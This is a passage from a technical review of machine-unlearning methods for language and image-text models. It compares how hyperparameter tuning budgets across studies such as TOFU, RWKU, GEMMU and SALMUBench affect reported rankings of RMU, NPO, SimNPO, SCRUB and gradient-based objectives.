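Current practice ranges from long automatic searches to fixed settings. *Learning What to Forget* uses Bayesian optimization, in which the results of earlier trials guide the choice of later ones. On TOFU, each method received 50 trials with a 1-billion-parameter model, starting from the settings recommended in the method's original paper. The researchers then applied the best setting to an 8-billion-parameter model and tried five learning rates. On RWKU, they ran 20 short trials at a fixed learning rate, followed by five full-length trials at different learning rates. They used cheap metrics to select settings throughout because one final evaluation cost about $180 in judge-model fees.

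With the larger tuning budget, RMU achieved a net score of 85.9 on the 8-billion-parameter model and the 10% forget set, compared with 75.6 for SatImp and 62.8 for SimNPO. *Learning What to Forget* notes that this contradicts earlier results and argues that small budgets often make strong baselines look weak.

RMU might do still better with a wider search. Its best learning rate in the first stage was 4.88 × 10⁻⁵, just below the upper limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its best layer was the lowest allowed. In the second stage, its learning rate was again near the upper limit. Dorna and colleagues' grid for RMU did not include that layer, and its values for the length of the target vector were 1, 10 and 100, whereas the longer search selected 4.39. The two studies used different model sizes and scores, so their RMU results are not directly comparable. Still, a search with 27 trials can do worse than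 one with only a few if its range excludes good settings.

The same search had a different weakness with JensUn. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the selected run had a forget quality of 98.0, but its win rate against the original model on general requests was only 11%, and its text had become highly repetitive. The selection metric included neither win rate nor repetition. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on a smaller model and a different dataset, JensUn forgot almost as thoroughly with a win rate near 50%. A search that checked the quality of general answers might have found a similar setting here.

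The researchers also overrode the automatic choice once. SatImp's highest-scoring trial on RWKU left an overlap of 0.132 with the forgotten answers, which they considered too high, so they used the second-best trial, which left 0.069. They accepted the top trials for NPO and DPO, even though these left more overlap, at 0.236 and 0.499. The exception gave SatImp a stronger run than the automatic choice would have, though its final RWKU score was still below that of simple weighted ascent.

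Boglioni and colleagues ran a separate grid search for each of two model sizes but do not report how many settings they tried. For SimNPO, they chose a retain weight of 0.01 at 1 billion parameters and 0.5 at 7 billion, with the same forget weight, learning rate and number of epochs. Using the smaller model's setting for the larger model would have reduced the retain weight by a factor of 50. *Learning What to Forget* adjusts only the learning rate in its second stage, which could not correct such a difference.

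Even at the separately tuned setting, SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for the smaller model, which may have had less general knowledge to lose. The larger model still predicted every token of the retained personal details correctly. If the search used only the forget and retain details, it could not have detected the drop in MMLU.

The settings also didn't carry over equally well to every kind of information. Boglioni and colleagues tuned them on forgetting driver's licence numbers while keeping email addresses. In the final test on the smaller model, SimNPO preserved all of the retained details when the information to be forgotten was email addresses, phone numbers or licence numbers. When it was birth cities, the share of retained tokens that the model predicted correctly fell to 73%.

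At the other end of the range, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) uses largely shared settings for eleven methods. On TOFU, the learning rate is 10⁻⁵ for nine of them and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for NPO and SimNPO. These settings are the same for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Most runs last 10 epochs, but gradient ascent stops after 2.5 and CE-U after one, because longer runs made the models collapse. The paper therefore adjusts strength individually for the methods most prone to collapse, but not for most of the others.

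NPO's results show how much such choices can matter. Tiwary and colleagues give its forget and retain losses equal weight and report that performance on retained data collapses. In *Learning What to Forget*, the search gave the retain loss 34 times the weight of the forget loss and roughly halved the learning rate. On the same 8-billion-parameter model and 10% forget set, NPO then lost only 5% of its score on retained questions, but it also forgot less, with a forget quality of 48.0. The scores differ between the papers, but the most likely explanation is that the two NPO runs lie at different points on one trade-off curve.

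Tiwary and colleagues use the eleven methods as starting points for their own procedure, meant to let a provider show that a deletion took place. Adding the procedure raises average forget and retain scores on the largest model from about 0.75 to about 0.90. Part of the rise in retention occurs because the procedure generates its answers with the original model and rejects those that reveal forgotten content. Better-tuned starting points would probably have left less room for improvement.

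## Which differences between objectives remain after tuning

Some reported gaps between unlearning objectives nearly disappeared once the older objectives were tuned better. Other gaps remain, including a few where one objective makes the model forget more and damages it less. Each gap in the published rankings therefore needs to be checked separately.

### The case that tuning explains the gaps

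Researchers who propose a new objective often run older ones with settings borrowed from another paper, and those settings can fail badly on a new model or dataset. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that without extensive tuning, all its baselines either barely unlearned or ruined the model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* reviews eight earlier benchmarks for models that take images and text. Five used one configuration for every method, two chose settings for each method, and one did not list its settings.

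Some objectives' leads over others have also disappeared when researchers controlled strength or retuned the baselines. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty matched NPO on exact text in Wang and colleagues' calibrated results for TOFU's 5% forget set. RMU overtook several newer methods after the long search in *Learning What to Forget*, and Dorna and colleagues found that their rankings were sensitive to how they combined the scores. One could argue that the remaining gaps come from searches that were still too small.

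### The case that objectives move a model in different directions

An objective's loss function determines the direction in which a run moves the weights, and changing the learning rate can't make one objective's direction match another's. Two objectives can therefore remove the same answer but affect its paraphrases and neighbouring facts differently.

This view makes a testable prediction about trade-off curves. Let $b_B(u)$ be the most that objective B forgets in any run with a utility loss of at most $u$. Suppose a run of objective A loses $u_A$ and forgets $b_A$, and that it beats B on both counts, so that $u_A\le u_B$ and $b_A>b_B(u_B)$. Because $b_B$ cannot fall as the allowed loss grows,

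$$b_B(u_A)\le b_B(u_B)<b_A.$$

Therefore, when B is weakened until its utility loss is as low as A's, it still forgets less than A, and it can match A's forgetting only at a utility loss above $u_B$. In that case, strength does not explain A's lead. This argument assumes that B's curve includes its well-tuned runs, so the disagreement between the two views is about whether more tuning would raise B's curve to A's point.

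### Nine methods on images and text

GEMMU, the benchmark in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, runs a separate hyperparameter search for each method and tests it on unseen examples. It covers 139 concepts, which are real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and assigns each to either the forget set or the retain set. Unlearning uses five images of each concept, and the test uses ten others with reworded questions. The questions either show a picture or only name the concept, and both kinds come in multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer formats.

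The researchers unlearned from two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, by training small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. They chose each method's settings by its average score on retain examples minus its average score on forget examples, using only the training images and questions. They picked the best of eight epochs by the same measure, separately for each kind of concept. Every run used the same random seed.

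On LLaVA, whether RMU or the KL version of ascent won depended on the learning rate, which shows why the rate was tuned separately for each objective. RMU won clearly at a shared rate of 10⁻⁵, where the KL version had barely begun to unlearn, but the KL version won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate later chosen for both. Training on "I don't know" answers was just as sensitive to the learning rate. For Qwen3-VL and the fruits, three of the four rates left accuracy on the forgotten concepts essentially unchanged after eight epochs.

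Unlearning settings from benchmarks with invented facts may also be too weak to remove real ones. Researchers fine-tuned models on invented people and landmarks, then used NPO with the same settings to unlearn both invented and real concepts. Scores fell sharply within one epoch on the invented concepts but much more slowly on the real ones.

The next table shows the average of the six published test scores for each model, and it includes three new methods. SCRUB moves the model's predictions away from those of a frozen copy on forget examples and towards them on retain examples. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers. MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

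| Method | LLaVA, forgotten | LLaVA, retained | LLaVA rank | Qwen3-VL, forgotten | Qwen3-VL, retained | Qwen3-VL rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 | | 73.0 | 71.5 | |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 1 | 7.6 | 61.2 | 2 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 4 | 16.4 | 75.4 | 1 |
| "I don't know" answers | 36.6 | 71.0 | 2 | 35.8 | 67.2 | 3 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 23.6 | 57.6 | 3 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 7 |
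| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 5 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 4 |
| MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 6 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 5 |
| LLMU | 38.9 | 40.5 | 7 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.2 | 36.3 | 8 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 8 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | 9 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 9 |

The researchers conclude that simple methods perform best, since gradient difference and SCRUB are among the oldest of the nine methods. They also note that MANU beat gradient difference on an earlier benchmark. Tuning may have caused the reversal, but the earlier benchmark also used invented people and tested forgetting differently.

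The largest gap in the table comes mainly from the retain term. Gradient ascent and gradient difference use the same forget loss, but gradient ascent lost the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be retained equally, while gradient difference, which adds a retain term, kept most of the latter. NPO, which the paper describes without a retain term, failed in the same way as gradient ascent.

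Some of the ranks depend on whether improvements in retained scores count. Unlearning with "I don't know" answers raised LLaVA's accuracy on retained fill-in-the-blank questions with images from 40.4% to 87.8%, presumably because the model also trained on retain examples. With each retained score capped at its original level, this method drops from second to fourth on LLaVA, but gradient difference still ranks first there and SCRUB still ranks first on Qwen3-VL.

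The search ranges were also too narrow to include some methods' best settings. Eight of the nine methods have a learning rate, and 11 of the 16 searches across the two models ended at the highest rate tried. For the KL version on Qwen3-VL, the highest rate tried was 2 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the rate chosen on LLaVA, and the run removed almost nothing. Its fall from third place to seventh is probably due to the search range rather than the loss function.

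### Testing gradient difference's first place for strength

Gradient difference ranks first on LLaVA because it removes knowledge of a concept whether a question shows the concept or names it. On multiple-choice questions with pictures of the forgotten concepts, gradient difference had an accuracy of 4.3% and RMU 4.5%. On questions that only named the concepts, gradient difference scored 0% and RMU 74.1%.

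Gradient difference forgot more broadly than RMU, but it also did more damage on the same kind of test. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of retained concepts fell from 72.3% to 48.5% with gradient difference, but only to 65.7% with RMU. A gentler run of gradient difference might have kept as much as RMU and still forgotten more broadly, but the published results include no such run. The search tried four learning rates for gradient difference and did not vary its retain weight.

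The average over six tests hides this drop because gradient difference raised several of the other retained scores. For example, its accuracy on retained concepts rose from 40.4% to 54.6% on fill-in-the-blank questions with images. Its lead over RMU therefore depends on which utility test is used, and the results include no test of general ability, such as MMLU, that could help decide between the two.

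The score of 0% also suggests that the run was too strong. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that had only lost the knowledge would guess correctly about a quarter of the time. A model that never chooses the right option has either learned to avoid it or stopped giving usable answers.

### SCRUB and RMU at nearly the same utility loss

On Qwen3-VL's multiple-choice questions, SCRUB and RMU happen to match closely in direct forgetting and retention, but they differ greatly on questions that name the forgotten concepts.

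| Model | Method | Forgotten, image | Retained, image | Retained, text | Forgotten, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Before unlearning | 88.8% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| | SCRUB | 3.1% | 84.1% | 87.0% | 41.2% |
| | RMU | 2.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| LLaVA | Before unlearning | 74.9% | 72.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| | SCRUB | 19.2% | 69.5% | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| | RMU | 4.5% | 65.7% | 75.9% | 74.1% |

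After RMU, Qwen3-VL no longer recognised the forgotten landmarks in pictures but could still answer almost every question that named them. SCRUB also removed about half of the accuracy on named concepts. On text-only questions about forgotten concepts, SCRUB scored lower than RMU in other formats too, with 31.3% against 76.9% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20.6 against 59.2 on free answers. SCRUB's retained scores were at least as good as RMU's in every format except multiple-choice questions with images, where they were 0.2 points lower. Greater strength, as measured by utility loss, therefore cannot explain why the model forgot more after SCRUB, so the objective seems to matter.

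The contrast does not replicate on LLaVA, where both methods left about 75% accuracy on named concepts. SCRUB's run may have been too weak there, since it left 19.2% accuracy on images and used the highest learning rate in its search. A stronger run might have lowered accuracy on the text questions, but it might also have done more damage.

The Qwen3-VL result is also a limited test of breadth. The forget set contains text-only questions as well as images, so RMU seems to have failed on a kind of question it was trained to forget, rather than on a new format. Every run also applied RMU at layer 7, where pictures and names may still have separate representations, so a later layer might have given a different result. The evidence favours SCRUB over this version of RMU on one model.

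### A limit that a higher learning rate cannot remove

In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) varied the learning rate to check whether some methods fail at every strength. They studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image rather than writing text. They trained one CLIP model on about 400 million ordinary image-caption pairs, and a second on the same pairs plus 60,000 that link the faces of 774 invented people to private details such as phone numbers. The goal of unlearning is to make the second model behave like the first.

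Direct forgetting is measured by how highly the model ranks the correct caption for a face among 2,001 candidates. The score is the average of 1 divided by that caption's rank, so it is 1 if the caption always comes first. The model with the private pairs scored 0.236 and the target model 0.001. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday images, measures general knowledge. It was 63.8% before unlearning.

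The sweep covered two of the nine methods. One trains on the forget images with harmless captions. At its usual learning rate, it reached a score of 0.055 and an ImageNet accuracy of 62.9%. Higher rates lowered ImageNet accuracy further but never brought the score down to the target. Four times as much training at the usual rate lowered the score to 0.035, still above the target, with an ImageNet accuracy of 61.7%.

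The other method, gradient ascent on the forget set, left a score of 0.009 with an ImageNet accuracy of 63.0%. It reached the target only at learning rates that pushed ImageNet accuracy well below its original level. At nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, ascent forgot much more of the training pairs than harmless captions did. But ascent also lowered the match between images and captions for people outside the forget set from 0.321 to 0.063, compared with 0.288 for harmless captions. Matching the methods on ImageNet accuracy would hide almost all of this damage.

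Selvas-Sala and colleagues also tested a format that was not used during unlearning, a name followed only by the private detail. The next table compares ascent with DELETE, which lowers the similarity of forget pairs while keeping the similarity of retain pairs at its original level. One unit of training covers as many pairs as the forget set contains.

| Run | Full captions | Name and detail only | Other people's captions | ImageNet |
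|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.322 | 0.183 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
| Target model | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Ascent, 5 units | 0.055 | 0.204 | 0.063 | 63.0% |
| Ascent, 15 units | −0.450 | 0.143 | −0.449 | 60.4% |
| DELETE, 5 units | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 63.2% |

After five units, both methods had greatly reduced the similarity of the full captions at almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but only DELETE had also weakened the link in its bare form. Ascent needed three times as much training to get below the target on the bare form, and ImageNet accuracy then fell by 3.4 points, so more ascent did not match DELETE's breadth at the same accuracy. However, DELETE almost erased the captions of people who should have been kept. Unlike ascent, DELETE trains on retain pairs, so the gap may come from the retain term rather than from how each method forgets.

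Both of these studies involve images. A model takes in a picture and a name through different pathways, but it takes in two wordings of a question the same way, as text, so gaps between objectives could be smaller in text-only models.

### Gaps that tuning removes in text-only models

JensUn's lead over gradient difference on RWKU shrank when another group tuned both objectives. Singh and colleagues used passages of text to make Phi-3, a small language model, unlearn facts about ten famous people, then tested it with reworded questions. JensUn reduced the share of recoverable facts by 92% on ordinary questions, compared with 72% for gradient difference, and by 82% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, compared with 75%.

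*Learning What to Forget* repeated the test with the same model, a similar scoring method and a separate hyperparameter search for each objective. The reductions were 85.4% for JensUn and 81.9% for gradient difference, with almost equal losses on the facts to be kept (36.1% and 36.7%). The gap between the reductions was 3.5 points, compared with 7 to 20 in the earlier test. The two studies used different judge models, which may account for part of the change.

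The same paper also reports gaps between methods that, like ATWU, give each word of a forget answer its own weight. These gaps, too, look like differences in strength. The methods get the weights in different ways, such as from the model's uncertainty or by comparing two other models. The table covers Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 10% forget set, with reworded questions for both forgetting and retention. The "saturated" loss is the one that weighted ascent uses.

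| Source of the word weights | Forget loss | Loss on retained facts | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU's learned scores | Plain ascent | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| Difference between two models | Plain ascent | 4.1% | 31.3% |
| Word probabilities | Plain ascent | 6.9% | 42.6% |
| Correct labels | Plain ascent | 7.9% | 47.4% |
| Model's uncertainty | Plain ascent | 9.3% | 48.7% |
| Difference between word-sequence models | Plain ascent | 15.8% | 55.4% |
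| No weights | Saturated ascent | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| ATWU's learned scores | Saturated ascent | 3.4% | 61.9% |
| SatImp's importance scores | Saturated ascent | 4.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct labels | Saturated ascent | 3.9% | 90.2% |

Among the six runs with plain ascent, those that forgot more also lost more retained knowledge, so all six could lie on a single trade-off curve. Even labels that correctly mark the words to forget did not give a clearly better trade-off. Ranking by forgetting alone would favour the comparison of word-sequence models, which led to more forgetting than the correct labels but also to twice the loss of retained knowledge.

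### Gaps that tuning leaves

Combining word weights with saturated ascent puts the results well above that curve. With ATWU's scores, changing only the forget loss raised forgetting from 31.0% to 61.9%, while the loss on retained facts stayed below 4%. With the correct labels, saturated ascent produced more forgetting and less damage than plain ascent. Making the plain-ascent run weaker or stronger could not close that gap, though tuning it better might narrow it. The runs were not repeated with other seeds, but the forget set has 400 questions, so sampling error is only a few points.

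The saturated loss on a word with probability $p$ is $p^\beta\log p$. Its derivative, $p^{\beta-1}(1+\beta\log p)$, is zero at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, where the loss is lowest. With $\beta=0.5$, this probability is 0.14. Training moves the word's probability towards this value, where the gradient is zero, whereas plain ascent keeps lowering it. The two losses therefore differ in the probability they lead to as well as in how fast they change it.

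Saturated ascent without word weights, however, did no better than the plain-ascent curve. It forgot 50.0% at a retained loss of 8.5%, between two runs of plain ascent with similar results. *Learning What to Forget* argues that saturation matters more than perfect word labels, but it bases this on a net score only 2 points higher than that of plain ascent with the correct labels. The larger gains required both saturation and word weights.

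The forget loss also mattered when objectives learned word weights in the same way. On RWKU, forgetting minus retained loss was 6.4 for DPO, 18.9 for NPO, 37.8 for SimNPO and 58.7 for saturated ascent. The objectives ranked in the same order without the weights. Each run had its own unlearning strength, so the sizes of the gaps are less reliable than the order.

NPO performed worse than gradient difference on RWKU in both groups' results. In Singh and colleagues' tests, 50.4% of the facts were still recoverable with ordinary questions after NPO, compared with 22.1% after gradient difference. Accuracy on facts to be kept was 38.0% with NPO and 40.4% with gradient difference. In *Learning What to Forget*, forgetting was 47.6% with NPO and 81.9% with gradient difference, and NPO again lost slightly more of the retained knowledge. Weaker unlearning doesn't easily explain the gap, because NPO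 also lost more of the knowledge to be kept, and neither does one unlucky hyperparameter search, because the gap appeared in both groups' results.

The order reverses on TOFU. With the 8-billion-parameter model, tuned NPO forgot more than gradient difference (48.0% against 39.7%) and lost less of the knowledge it was meant to retain (5.0% against 17.3%). The two objectives still differed after tuning on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions, so neither consistently forgets more broadly. The reversal could be due to the source of the facts, which is fine-tuning in TOFU and pre-training in RWKU, or to the forget set, which consists of questions in TOFU and passages in RWKU. RMU beat both objectives on TOFU, but the RWKU results do not include it.

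A clear gap also remains between SimNPO and the KL-based refusal objective in Singh and colleagues' main comparison. Their accuracy on retained facts was almost equal, at 50.4% and 51.3%, but 32% of the forgotten facts were recoverable after SimNPO, compared with 1% after the refusal objective. SimNPO also did worse on MMLU and on answers to general requests. Its collapse on MMLU at a higher learning rate suggests that strengthening it would widen those losses.

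An objective that still leads after tuning can fall behind when the models are trained further. The KL refusal objective and RMU had almost equal win rates on general requests (0.36 and 0.37), but the refusal objective left 1% of facts recoverable, compared with 12% for RMU. After the models trained on unrelated data, these figures rose to 40% for the refusal objective and 14% for RMU. With twice as many unlearning steps, the refusal objective still ended at 43%. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise found that methods that displace internal representations resist fine-tuning on unrelated data better than methods that act on predictions. It found the opposite for retraining on data from the forgotten domain.

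### Differences still untested at equal utility

The largest gap in the text-only evidence concerns changes of format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that forgetting depended strongly on the task's format for every method it tested. This shows that objectives often produce narrow forgetting, but not which objective would produce the broadest forgetting at equal utility loss.

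Choosing the utility test for that comparison is difficult because refusal methods appear to do little damage on multiple-choice tests. In the same study, refusal training and DPO barely changed scores on multiple-choice versions of MMLU and TruthfulQA, but substantially lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. If methods were matched on MMLU, a refusal method could be run at a higher unlearning strength than the others, and the extra forgetting would be wrongly attributed to its loss function.

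The contrast between SCRUB and RMU also has no text-only counterpart. A direct test would unlearn facts from questions, tune both methods to the same loss on free answers about other facts, and then have the models complete passages that contain the unlearned facts. The search would have to include RMU's layer, and each setting would need several seeds.
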